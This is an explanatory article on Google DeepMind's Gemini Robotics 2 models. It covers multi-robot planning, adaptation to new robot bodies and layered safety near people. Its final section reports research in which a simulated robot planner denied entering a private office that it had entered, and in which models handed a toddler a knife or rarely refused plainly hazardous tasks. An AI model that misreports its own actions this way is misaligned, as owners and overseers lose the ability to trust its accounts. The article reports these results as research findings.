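One robot needs 240 seconds, and two need 180, which is 25% less. The second robot saves 60 seconds by coiling the hose during the other three steps. Those three must happen in order, because the tools have to wait for a clear bench and the kit can't close until the tools are in it, so they take 180 seconds however many robots are available. If no step had to wait, two robots could finish in 120 seconds, with one doing the carrying and the hose while the other dealt with the kit.

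In general, the shortest possible time T obeys

T ≥ max(W / n, C)

where W is the total work, n is the number of robots and C is the length of the longest chain. Here W is 240 seconds and C is 180, so a third robot would save nothing.

Handovers reduce the time saved. If the Duo can't leave the bench, Apollo has to clear it, let the Duo pack the tools, and then come back for the kit. If each of these two handovers takes 10 seconds for a message and a check of the scene, the job takes 200 seconds and the saving falls to 17%.

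The garage demonstration may have saved no time. If the first robot stood idle after it called on the second, the two worked one after the other, and the pair would have been faster than a single robot only if each was quicker at its own part. Such differences in speed are a sensible reason to use different robots, since a fixed pair of arms may well pack tools faster than a humanoid that also has to balance. But this benefit needs to be measured separately from the benefit of working in parallel.

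SiliconANGLE reported that ER 2 can split a long chore among several robots to finish it faster. That is plausible for a chore such as clearing toys from two rooms, where almost no step has to wait for another.

### Seeing the same scene and keeping out of the way

Robots working together also need a common way to describe where things are. If Apollo and the Duo face each other across a bench, a bottle on Apollo's left is on the Duo's right, so a message from Apollo about "the bottle on the left" would send the Duo to the wrong side. Calling it "the bottle next to the vice" avoids the problem as long as both robots can see the vice.

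Some teams of robots share a map with exact coordinates instead. This allows finer work, but each robot has to know precisely where it is on the map. If a robot's estimate of the direction it is facing is off by one degree, it will map an object 2 metres away about 3.5 centimetres from its true position, which could make a table-top gripper miss a handle.

Messages between planners are too slow to prevent collisions. If two hands move towards each other at half a metre a second each, the gap closes by a metre every second. ER 2 processes at most one video frame a second, so the hands could go from a metre apart to touching between two frames. Even with a VLA that processes four images a second, the hands would still get 25 centimetres closer between images.

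The simplest way to prevent collisions is to keep the robots apart. The planners can allow only one robot at the bench at a time, which takes just one message when the bench becomes free. But more steps then have to happen in sequence, which loses some of the time saved by using two robots. Robots that must work closer together need fast software that tracks both bodies and stops an arm before it hits the other robot. DeepMind hasn't described such software for the pair.

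### When a partner fails

A robot working in a team has to detect its partner's mistakes as well as its own, because it may act on them. If Apollo's planner wrongly reports that the bench is clear, the Duo may start packing around a spray bottle, or pack the bottle too. If the report never arrives, the Duo could wait indefinitely. It would help to set a time limit after which the Duo's planner checks the bench and requests an update.

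A second robot can also catch errors, because it has its own cameras. ER 2's overall error rate in DeepMind's video tests was 17.6%. If two copies each missed failed steps at that rate, made their mistakes independently, and both had to approve a step before the job moved on, about 3% of failures would get past them.

The real gain would be smaller because two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, especially when their cameras have similar views. Requiring both to agree would also cause more false alarms, since either copy could hold up a step that had gone well.

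MindStudio says robots in DeepMind's demonstrations recovered from failed grasps and unsteady steps. It doesn't describe one robot taking over after another failed, which would be a harder test of teamwork than a smooth handover.

### One planner or several?

A developer can connect every robot to a single planner or give each robot its own. Both can work, but they tend to fail in different ways.

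| | One planner for all robots | One planner for each robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | A single list of steps | Each planner relies on messages for its partner's progress |
| Camera images | One model processes them all | Each model processes its own robot's |
| If a planner stops working | Every robot stops | The others can continue if they detect the problem |
| Typical mistake | One robot stands idle while the planner deals with another | Two robots go for the same object, or each waits for the other |

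Giving each of two robots its own planner avoids problems that come with sharing one. Video from two robots fills ER 2's memory for the current job twice as fast. And because ER 2 is meant to wait for each movement to finish, a single session could leave one robot standing still whenever the other moved. A developer could work around this waiting, but separate planners avoid it altogether. A single planner still seems simpler in one respect, because two planners could produce conflicting plans for which robot does what.

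Separate planners have more to keep track of as the team grows, because any two robots might need to agree on something. The number of pairs rises from one in a team of two to 45 in a team of ten.

DeepMind appears to have used a separate planner for each robot. According to MindStudio, each robot ran an independent copy of the same model, did its own reasoning and exchanged information about the state of the task. The messaging function in Google's sample code fits this account, since it gives "duo" as an example of another robot's name. The robot speaks each message aloud before delivering it to its partner, so a person in the room can follow the exchange.

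However, Google's documentation also describes robots that report their progress and delegate parts of a job "through a shared session". A session is one continuous connection to a model, so this could mean that a single copy of ER 2 serves both robots. But the line comes from a list of things developers can build, not from a description of the demonstration. Google may also be using "shared session" loosely to mean that the robots exchange messages.

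### What "shared semantic understanding" covers

Hansen and Xu write that different machines communicate through "a shared semantic understanding", but they don't define the phrase. It probably means that both planners use words in the same way, because they are copies of one model. If Apollo's planner sends a message that the tools are ready to pack, the Duo's planner will probably link "tools" to the same objects on the bench and "pack" to a similar result.

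This is useful for robots with different bodies. Apollo and the Duo have different joints, so the Duo couldn't use a list of Apollo's joint angles, but each robot's VLA can turn a sentence about the bench into suitable movements. The two robots may also have shared a VLA, since the checkpoint that Humanoid Guide described can run both types.

The phrase probably doesn't cover a shared map or joint control of the two bodies. Two robots carrying a long table would need to match their speed and force many times a second, which they can't do by exchanging sentences. Nothing DeepMind has published about the pair involves this kind of work.

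### Figure's two humanoids and other earlier work

Seventeen months earlier, in February 2025, Figure had announced Helix with a video of two of its humanoids working together to put away groceries they had not handled before. Both robots ran identical model weights, and Figure said that neither needed training for a particular role. The robots coordinated through instructions in ordinary language. For example, one might be told to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right, while the other was told to take the bag and put it in a drawer.

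Figure's robots passed objects directly from hand to hand, which the accounts of DeepMind's demonstration don't describe. Both robots hold the bag for a moment, and the giver has to let go at the right time. DeepMind paired two different robots, while Figure used two identical humanoids. DeepMind's planners also seem to have worked out the handover themselves, whereas Figure's example instructions already divide the work between the robots. Figure didn't publish a success rate for the groceries either.

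Researchers had robots' planners talk to each other before either company did. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) gave each robot arm its own language model and had the models discuss which arm should do what. The models then proposed paths for the arms. Software checked the paths for collisions and returned any errors, so the models could revise their plan before anything moved. Checking in advance is one way to deal with a planner being too slow to stop a collision in progress.

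*Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared a central planner, separate planners and two mixtures of these on four simple simulated tasks. In one mixture, a central model proposed a plan and each robot's own model could object to it. This mixture had the highest success rate on all four tasks and coped best as the number of robots grew. The result suggests that DeepMind's design may be adequate for two robots but less suitable for a warehouse with twenty.

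A large test from Meta gives the best reason to compare several robots with one. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,000 simulated household tasks for a person and a robot to do together. People completed 93% of the tasks, while language models completed 30% when they didn't have perfect information about the house. When the models were paired with real people, each pair needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together, and about 1.1 times as many as one person working alone.

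The robot partner therefore made the job take slightly longer. The models had trouble keeping track of what had already been done and recovering from errors. Those models are now old, and ER 2 may be much better at both. But a team can finish a job on video and still be slower than one of its members working alone, so checking Parada's claim about speed requires timing a single robot on the same job.

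## What does adapting to a new robot body in hours involve?

To adapt Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to a new robot, a developer records people steering that robot through a task, trains the model further on the recordings, and tests the result. The "few hours" in DeepMind's publicity most likely refers to the length of the recordings for one task. When DeepMind tried this on two unfamiliar robots, the adapted model succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on one and 75.6% on the other. Its predecessor did much worse on both.

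### Why a skill doesn't carry over by itself

A VLA outputs numbers for particular joints, and a different arm needs different numbers. For example, a two-joint arm that moves flat over a table might have an upper arm and a forearm of 30 centimetres each. To reach a can 52 centimetres straight ahead, it turns its shoulder 30 degrees to one side and bends its elbow 60 degrees back the other way. If the forearm were 25 centimetres long, the same angles would leave the hand 5 centimetres from the can. To reach it, the arm would need to turn its shoulder about 17 degrees and bend its elbow about 38 degrees.

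Engineers can avoid some of this by having the model command the position of the hand and using a geometric calculation to find the joint angles. But describing where a hand is and which way it points takes six numbers, so an arm needs at least six joints to place its hand freely. A Franka arm has seven joints and an ALOHA 2 arm has six, but an SO101 arm has only five. Some grasps in an ALOHA recording are therefore impossible for an SO101, which has to approach the object another way.

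The camera images change too. Suppose the model has learned that a can in the middle of the picture is straight ahead. If the new robot's camera points 10 degrees further left, a can half a metre straight ahead appears where the old camera would have shown a can about 9 centimetres to the right.

Robots also differ in reach. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, most of DeepMind's ALOHA recordings show work on a table top, but the Franka recordings include tools hanging on an upright panel, beyond the ALOHA arms' usual range of motion. Differences between hands and grippers are another problem.

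### Motion transfer

DeepMind introduced motion transfer, a training recipe, with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025 and combined it with a new model architecture. On-Device 2 also uses motion transfer. The model trains on recordings from several robots, and the recipe is meant to bring out what their movements have in common. For example, opening a drawer means gripping the knob and moving it away from the cabinet, whichever robot does it.

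The researchers tested the idea with 28 tasks. In each one, a robot attempted something that only a different robot's recordings covered.

| Robot in the test | Robot in the recordings | Tasks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOHA 2 | Franka arms | 10 | Hang tape on a wall, unplug a USB cable |
| Franka arms | ALOHA 2 or Apollo | 11 | Open a drawer by its knob, put socks in a bag |
| Apollo | ALOHA 2 | 7 | Put a shirt in a basket, wipe a pear with a towel |

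They compared three ways of training the model: on one robot's data, on all three robots' data, and on all three robots' data with motion transfer. This separates the effect of motion transfer from the effect of having more recordings. The models trained on one robot's data did badly. The other two models' results depended on how much data the robot already had.

| Robot | Its own data | Adding other robots' data | Adding motion transfer |
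| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALOHA 2 | Large | Helped less | Increased the benefit |
| Franka arms | Moderate | Helped | Helped further |
| Apollo | Scarce | Helped most | Had a weaker effect |

The Apollo result is awkward for DeepMind because a humanoid has the most to gain from other robots' recordings. Apollo gained a lot from those recordings, but the motion transfer recipe itself added less. The researchers suggest that motion transfer may work less well when two bodies are very different. Parada left out this qualification when she announced the model.

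The main scores also gave generous partial credit. A robot that picked up an orange belt and carried it towards a hook earned 0.8 out of 1, even if it never tried to hang the belt up. The researchers reported success rates alongside these scores to show that robots did finish tasks they had learned from another robot's data.

DeepMind has not disclosed how motion transfer works. The paper doesn't explain the new architecture, what the training optimises, or how one robot's movements are matched to another's. It gives no figures for the amount of data for each robot, only words such as "scarce". The model can learn from videos that contain no motor commands, so one guess is that it may represent movements in a form that doesn't depend on a particular robot's joints, then convert them into commands for each body at the end.

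All three robots in these experiments were in the training data and only the tasks were new, so the experiments didn't test adaptation to a new robot. Even so, the researchers gave the model extra training on the Franka arms to improve its success rate on a set of longer tasks. Adapting to a robot the model has never controlled is harder and requires recordings from that robot.

### Adapting the model step by step

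Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, a software kit for its robotics models, shows roughly what the process involves. Its documentation predates On-Device 2, so some details may have changed.

1. The developer connects the robot, so that the model receives its camera images and joint readings and the motors receive the model's commands.
2. An operator steers the robot through the task many times, with the objects in different places.
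3. The developer uploads the recordings and requests a training job, giving a task ID and a range of dates.
4. Training starts from the existing weights and adjusts them to fit the new recordings.
5. The developer downloads the new checkpoint, tests it on the robot, and records more demonstrations of whatever went wrong.

The fourth step is why a small number of recordings can be enough. The model can already recognise a mug and has learned many ways to pick things up, so it mainly needs new data on how this particular body moves. DeepMind's 2025 experiments with origami and other difficult tasks showed how much this earlier training helps.

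Testing may take longer than it sounds. DeepMind ran more than 90% of its test attempts for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, after carefully matching the simulated scenes to real ones. The model that did better in simulation usually did better on the real robot too. A developer with an unusual robot won't have such a simulation unless someone builds it, and without one would have to do most of the testing on the robot itself. At two minutes per attempt, including the time to put everything back, 50 attempts take an hour and 40 minutes.

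The first step can also be slow. People often steer an SO101 by moving a matching second arm by hand while the robot copies it. Someone whose robot has no such controls needs to build or buy them before recording anything. DeepMind's "few hours" presumably start after this work.

### What do the hours and examples count?

DeepMind has described the hours in four ways, which don't all mean the same thing.

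| Where | Wording | What it appears to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post, list of models | "a few hours of data" | Recordings |
| Launch post, section on On-Device 2 | "a few hours of adaptation time" | Training, or the whole process |
| Product page | "a few hours of training" | Training |
| Model card | "average hours per task" | Recordings for each task |

In the model card, which contains the actual results, Google DeepMind labels its graphs a "data scaling evaluation", meaning a test of how performance improves as the model gets more data. The hours on the graphs are therefore almost certainly hours of recordings, averaged across the tasks. If so, training the model takes additional time, and a robot with five jobs needs recordings of all five.

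Training may also take a few hours. In that case, Parada's figure and the one on the Google DeepMind product page would both be correct, but the full process would take longer than either.

DeepMind doesn't define the "examples" in its promise of "less than 200 examples", but they are probably demonstrations, each a recording of the robot doing the task from start to finish. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, used the two words interchangeably. The post's text gives 50 to 100 demonstrations for a new task, and a chart caption for the same test gives "fewer than 100 examples".

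"A few hours of data" and "less than 200 examples" could easily describe the same recordings. In the March 2025 tests in *Gemini Robotics*, 100 demonstrations amounted to between 15 minutes and an hour of recordings, or 9 to 36 seconds each. At that pace, 200 would take between half an hour and two hours. If each demonstration lasted a minute, 200 would take three hours and 20 minutes.

The operator would work for longer than that. If resetting the objects takes another minute after each one-minute demonstration, 200 demonstrations take six hours and 40 minutes, not counting breaks or failed recordings.

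DeepMind does not make clear whether the 200 examples are for one task or for everything the robot learns. The graphs suggest that it counts by task, and the training software takes a task ID. If so, five tasks could require up to 1,000 demonstrations, which would take about 33 hours at the pace above. If 200 is the total, each of the five tasks would get only 40.

### Results on the SO101 and Dexmate robots

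The model card compares On-Device 2 with the first On-Device model on two robots that were not part of either model's general training. Both models were then trained on increasing amounts of data from these robots.

| Robot | Model | Success with least data | Success with most data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| SO101 | First On-Device model | 0% | 6.7% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |
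| Dexmate | First On-Device model | 13.3% | 33.3% |

On the SO101, the new model did as well with the least data as the old one did with the most. More data also improved the new model by 47 percentage points there, compared with 7 for the old one.

But even with the most data, the adapted SO101 failed almost half the time, and the Dexmate robot failed about a quarter of the time. So DeepMind's claim that the model can adapt to a new robot in a few hours doesn't mean the robot will then do the job reliably.

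The scores may also be based on few attempts. All the SO101 scores are consistent with 15 attempts, and the Dexmate scores with 45. With eight successes in 15 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The gap between the two generations is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the older model would have succeeded only once in 15 attempts.

Hardware could explain some of the difference between the two robots' scores. The SO101 has small motors, and if its hand is 40 centimetres from the shoulder, one degree of looseness in that joint moves the hand by 7 millimetres. The lack of a sixth joint is also a disadvantage. But the two robots may also have had different tasks, so the scores can't show which one is harder to adapt to.

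It is also hard to know how much of the improvement comes from motion transfer. DeepMind trained the first On-Device model only for ALOHA robots, while On-Device 2 is designed for several types of body from the start. The newer model probably also differs in its base model and amount of training data. A version of On-Device 2 without motion transfer would have made a better comparison.

Parada says adaptation works even for robots with "drastically different shapes, sensors and degrees of freedom", and names Trossen's platform as a third example. The model card has no curve for the Trossen platform. Trossen makes the arms that ALOHA 2 uses, so its platform may be the least unfamiliar of the three. In Google DeepMind's video clips, the adapted robots shelve books, stack plates and move a chess piece, but the clips don't show how often the robots fail.

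Google DeepMind lists two weaknesses in the model card, unfamiliar tasks and robots with many degrees of freedom, and both affect adaptation. A developer who has adapted On-Device 2 to shelve books shouldn't expect it to fold shirts on the same robot without more recordings. The model also has to learn far more from 200 demonstrations to coordinate 50 joints than to coordinate 12.

Controlling the legs is a separate problem, since DeepMind's safety evaluation of the model didn't cover whole-body control. A humanoid that can handle cups at a table after a few hours of recordings would still need something else to make it walk. Motion transfer also had a weaker effect on Apollo, which is another reason to doubt that a whole humanoid could be adapted as quickly as a pair of arms.

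### Is a new body harder than a new task?

In June 2025, Parada wrote that the first On-Device model could adapt to new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations, apparently on the ALOHA robots it had already been trained on. The figure for On-Device 2 is higher, at "less than 200", but it is for adapting to a new body, which is a bigger change.

DeepMind tested the first model on seven tasks, including zipping up a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) confirms that the model used fewer than 100 examples. It succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the larger Gemini Robotics model and about 53% for the best previous on-device model, which DeepMind didn't name.

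The same model reached only 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate robot in the 2026 tests. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 68% because the tasks were different, but they suggest that the first model could learn a new task on a familiar robot much more easily than it could learn to control an unfamiliar one. On-Device 2 seems to have narrowed that gap, which is probably its most useful advance.

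Parada also reported in 2025 that DeepMind had adapted the first model to a pair of Franka arms and to the Apollo humanoid. The Franka arms folded a dress and assembled industrial belts, and Apollo handled objects it hadn't seen before. She didn't say how many demonstrations either robot needed, so outsiders can't tell whether On-Device 2 needs fewer.

Before On-Device 2, other developers had reported adapting models with similar amounts of data. Octo, an open model that Berkeley, Stanford and other laboratories released in 2024, adapted to new robot set-ups with about 100 demonstrations and less than five hours of training on one graphics card. It succeeded 72% of the time on average across six set-ups. OpenVLA, another open model from 2024, used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. When Physical Intelligence released π0 publicly in 2025, it said that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough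 to adapt the model to a variety of tasks.

By those standards, a few hours and 200 demonstrations are fairly ordinary. On-Device 2 could still be better than these models if it handles harder tasks or more unusual robot bodies with the same amount of data. Showing this would require testing every model on the same robot with the same demonstrations, but DeepMind's published curves compare On-Device 2 only with its predecessor.

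### Running the model without a network

On-Device 2 runs on a computer in or beside the robot, so the robot can keep working if the connection fails. A robot that relies on a cloud model has to stop when it runs out of queued commands. Running the model locally also removes the network delay.

A model running on the robot still needs time to process each image. If the network adds 50 milliseconds but the robot's computer takes 100 milliseconds longer than a server would, the local model is slower overall. DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 gives neither a response time nor the hardware the model needs.

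A smaller model also usually performs somewhat worse. Ars Technica's *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud* described the first On-Device model as only a little less accurate than the version that used a server. DeepMind's charts from 2025 mostly support this. On tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the local model's success rates ranged from about 52% to 74%, and the larger model's from 60% to 75%. The gap was 12 percentage points when the models learned new tasks from fewer than 100 examples. No one has published a comparison of On-Device 2 with the full Gemini Robotics 2.

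Only the finished model can run without a network. In the Safari SDK's workflow, the developer needs a connection to upload recordings and download the retrained checkpoint. The planner, ER 2, runs on Google's servers. An offline robot could therefore follow an instruction such as "put the plate on the rack", but it would need a different planner, or a person, to break "clean up the kitchen" into steps and check that each one had worked.

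## What keeps people near the robots safe?

The main protections for people near these robots are ordinary engineering measures: limits on force and speed, sensors that stop the machine, and enough distance from it. DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, adds some judgement about people and instructions. It scored 93.0% in a test of detecting people about a metre away, which is far better than its predecessor's score but much too low for the model to be the only safeguard.

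### Three ways to cause harm

Suppose Apollo 2 carries a full watering can through a room where a child is playing. It could walk into the child or fall on them. It could also cause harm while doing exactly what someone asked, for instance by watering a plant next to a power strip. Or the planner could have the robot fill the can from an unlabelled bottle without first checking with a person what is in it, and the bottle could contain bleach.

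| Hazard | Main safeguard | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot hits or falls on someone | Force and speed limits, distance sensors, balance control | Harm that takes no force, such as water on a socket |
| The instruction is harmful to carry out | A planner that refuses to pass it on | Dangers the planner doesn't recognise |
| The planner guesses when it should ask | A planner that can detect its own uncertainty | Wrong guesses made with confidence |

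A force limit would not stop a robot from pouring liquid onto a power strip, because pouring takes hardly any force. A planner might detect the danger and refuse the task, but it is too slow to correct a stumble.

### DeepMind's layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The safeguards fall into three groups: semantic safety (the models' understanding of what is dangerous), physical safety, and operational safety (roughly, how people set up and run the robot).

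The oldest safety layer is physical. When DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it kept traditional measures such as collision avoidance and force limits, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*. The low-level controllers for On-Device 2 still avoid collisions and limit force.

Extra safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the VLA and the planner use the same cameras, a dark room or a dirty lens affects both. A laser scanner that measures distance would probably still work in the dark, so it adds more protection than another model that uses the same cameras.

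A robot that uses On-Device 2 without a network loses the layer of protection that ER 2's judgement provides, and the VLA may not replace it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a study of household hazards, tested five VLAs from other developers. Their training data contained no refusals, so the models had learned to turn instructions into movements but not to refuse them. Parada told WIRED that DeepMind applies guardrails at each model layer, which suggests that its VLAs have some protection of their own, but the article doesn't describe it.

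### How fast can a robot safely bump into someone?

Engineers can protect people from a moving robot by stopping it before it touches anyone, or by keeping it slow enough that a bump does little harm. ISO, the international standards organisation, published guidance on the slower approach in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people (ISO/TS 15066). It treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

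v = F / √(mk)

F is the largest acceptable force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m is the combined effective mass of the person and robot, given by 1/m = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot).

Typical values for a brief bump to the chest are a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg for the person. With these values, a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at up to 0.93 metres a second. If a 70 kg humanoid walks into someone and its whole mass contributes to the impact, the limit falls to 0.35 metres a second, about a quarter of normal walking speed.

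The calculation overstates the danger from a humanoid, because its joints and any padding would absorb some of the impact. It still shows why a company can't just apply a robot arm's speed limit to a walking robot. Apollo 2 moves slowly in DeepMind's demos, which makes it less productive but safer for anyone in its way.

### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

If someone presses the emergency stop on an arm bolted to a table, the motors lose power and brakes hold the arm in place. A humanoid without power collapses if its joints go limp. If brakes lock the joints instead, it stays upright only if its centre of mass is above its feet and it isn't already moving, so a robot stopped in the middle of a step will probably topple.

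Industrial safety engineers distinguish several types of stop, and the difference matters much more for a humanoid:

| Type of stop | Fixed arm | Humanoid in mid-step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the power at once | Brakes hold the arm | Collapses or topples |
| Come to rest, then cut the power | Arm stays put | Safe if the robot first sits, kneels or leans on something |
| Come to rest with the power on | Motors hold the arm | Keeps balancing for as long as its hardware and software work |

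A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases up to about 620 joules when it falls. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tips over from standing, its head is moving at about 3.8 metres a second when it reaches a 45-degree lean, more than ten times the speed limit in the example above.

A humanoid needs working motors, sensors and balance software to stop safely, but emergency stops exist so that people don't have to rely on those parts when something has gone wrong. Parada writes that ER 2 can "bring the robot to a safe stop" if someone gets too close. On Apollo 2, this presumably means stopping with the power on, which helps when a person walks up to a working robot but not when the balance controller has failed.

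Keeping people at a distance is the most dependable fallback. A 1.7-metre robot that falls with an arm stretched above its head could hit someone more than 2 metres away. Keeping everyone farther away than that is practical in a fenced-off part of a factory, but a household robot has to come closer to do things like hand someone a mug.

Alexander Robey, a robotics safety researcher, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that in the past robots could often just shut down at preset limits, because engineers could anticipate most risks. He argues that robots with AI need more layers of protection because they handle many more kinds of input. Balancing robots also need more layers because shutting down can make them fall and hurt someone.

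### Standards for robots that balance

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose first part ISO revised in 2025. Together with the 2016 guidance on force, it covers many physical hazards. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) that such standards come from traditional automation, but they still consider them a good framework for testing what an AI-controlled robot physically does.

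In 2025, an ISO committee began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. The committee has to decide what counts as a safe stop and how far away people must stay in case the robot falls, questions that hardly arise with a fixed arm. Employers can train workers and mark the floor to keep them out of a robot's fall zone. Homes are harder to make safe because toddlers can't be trained to stay clear.

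Until such rules are in force, a company can follow the parts of the existing standards that fit its robot and make its own argument for safety where they don't. The robot may well be safe, but customers will find it harder to compare suppliers' claims.

### How well does ER 2 detect people?

In Hansen and Xu's post, DeepMind charts two safety scores for the planner. The first, safety instruction following, tests whether the planner respects physical constraints while it reasons about a task. The second, human proximity, tests whether it detects people near the robot.

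| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Change in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety instruction following | 47.2% | 97.9% | 52.8% to 2.1% |
| Human proximity at one metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 48.9% to 7.0% |

ER 2 also beat the other frontier models in the comparison on both tests. Its improvement over ER 1.6 is very large for three and a half months, partly because ER 1.6 did so poorly. If the proximity test uses yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, ER 1.6 did no better than chance.

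Suppose the remaining 7% are all missed people and the model is the only safeguard. If people approach the robot 20 times an hour, ER 2 would miss 1.4 of those approaches on average. Over just ten approaches, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours. The two rates measure slightly different things, but they differ by a factor of more than a million, so the mismatch doesn't change the conclusion.

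Most misses wouldn't injure anyone, because the robot might be standing still or the person might step aside. Some of the 7% could be false alarms, which stop the robot needlessly. The camera also gives the model more than one image in which to spot a person, although a child half hidden behind a sofa in one image is likely to be half hidden in the next.

Even a planner that detected everyone who came within one metre of the robot would often do so too late. Safety engineers often assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second. ER 2 processes one video frame a second, so someone could go from well outside the one-metre zone to touching the robot between frames. If the next frame takes a full second to arrive, ER 2 takes half a second to respond and the robot needs another half-second to stop, the person covers 3.2 metres in total.

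In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it automatically once the area was clear. The robot gets more done this way because nobody has to press a button each time a person walks past. But ER 2 could also restart the robot too early, for example if it wrongly judges the area clear when someone right beside the robot has bent down behind a table.

Parada calls stopping for people "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but that doesn't show how reliably the models do it. On its safety page, which takes its examples from Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind says that the models' ability to detect people and stop is ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated scanner would have to detect people and trigger the stop, with ER 2 as an additional safeguard.

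ER 2's judgement is more useful for hazards a scanner can't recognise. A scanner can measure that something is 80 centimetres away, but it can't identify it as a toddler reaching for a hot cup.

### ASIMOV-2.0

DeepMind tests this sort of judgement with a series of benchmarks named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer behind the Three Laws of Robotics. Jindal and colleagues introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in 2025. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 short AI-generated videos, both based on American hospital injury reports, plus 164 images that come with a limit on what the robot may do. In one example, the robot can lift up to 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up.

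The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in the text tests 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on images and videos. Every model broke the physical limits in more than a third of the image tests, and the worst model did so in 75%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick the last moment in a video at which a robot could have prevented the injury, its answer was within half a second of the correct time in only 56% of cases.

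The image test resembles the safety instruction following test on which ER 2 scored 97.9%. Jindal and colleagues also found that models did much better after training on written reasoning about such limits, and similar training could explain part of ER 2's improvement over ER 1.6. But a model can learn to answer a type of test question without becoming equally careful on a moving robot.

### ASIMOV-Agentic

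ASIMOV-2.0 tests a model with questions about danger, while ASIMOV-Agentic, which DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether a planner safely directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Hansen and Xu say ASIMOV-Agentic covers four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person to clarify. According to gmagazine, the dataset is on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

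The watering can provides an example of each ability. These are illustrations, not cases from the dataset.

| Ability | Situation | Safe response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce constraints | The robot may not handle liquids near electrical equipment, and the plant is beside a power strip | Don't call the VLA to pour |
| Monitor the surroundings | A child walks between the robot and the plant | Call the stop function |
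| Judge feasibility | The can weighs more than the robot can lift | Say that the task isn't possible |
| Ask for clarification | Two bottles have no labels | Ask which one contains water |

DeepMind's launch posts leave the detailed results to a separate *Safety Technical Report*.

A planner that refuses everything never makes a dangerous call, so a test of refusals also needs to include safe requests. *Look Before You Jump In* includes harmless versions of its household scenes to detect excessive caution. It runs each hazardous scene with the original instruction and three rewordings to test whether a model recognises the hazard or only reacts to certain words. For VLAs, the study has to count doing nothing as a refusal, so a VLA that stands still because it is confused gets the same score as one that has recognised the danger.

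Deciding when to ask is harder to score, because the right answer depends on what could go wrong. A planner should ask when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. If a question costs 1 unit and a puddle on the floor costs 5, the planner should ask when it is more than 20% unsure. If the wrong bottle could poison someone, at a cost of 1,000 units, it should ask at 0.1%. No fixed confidence level works for both cases, so the planner has to estimate the harm as well as its own chance of error.

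People also get tired of answering questions. An owner who has to confirm every bottle will soon say yes without looking, which removes the protection the question was supposed to give.

### Do good answers lead to safe behaviour?

A planner can answer safety questions correctly and still behave dangerously when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well to text descriptions of the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

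In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who relied on the planner's own account of the day would not have learned about the entry.

The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often a real robot would do such things. The models tested also weren't specialists like ER 2. But ER 2's 97.9% comes from reasoning tasks too, and the study gives good reason not to treat that score as the share of real jobs ER 2 would do safely.

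In at least one test on real robots, AI models rarely refused hazardous tasks. In September 2026, the research group Robocurve asked three AI models controlling two-armed robots to carry out five plainly hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reported 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Some of the other 278 attempts may have failed harmlessly, and ER 2 wasn't among the three models. Popular AI concluded that refusal is a weak safeguard and that the machine itself needs limits. DeepMind makes the same argument for having several layers of safety.

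DeepMind also tests how well its models resist deliberate misuse. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports scores of 82% for ER 2 and 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model.

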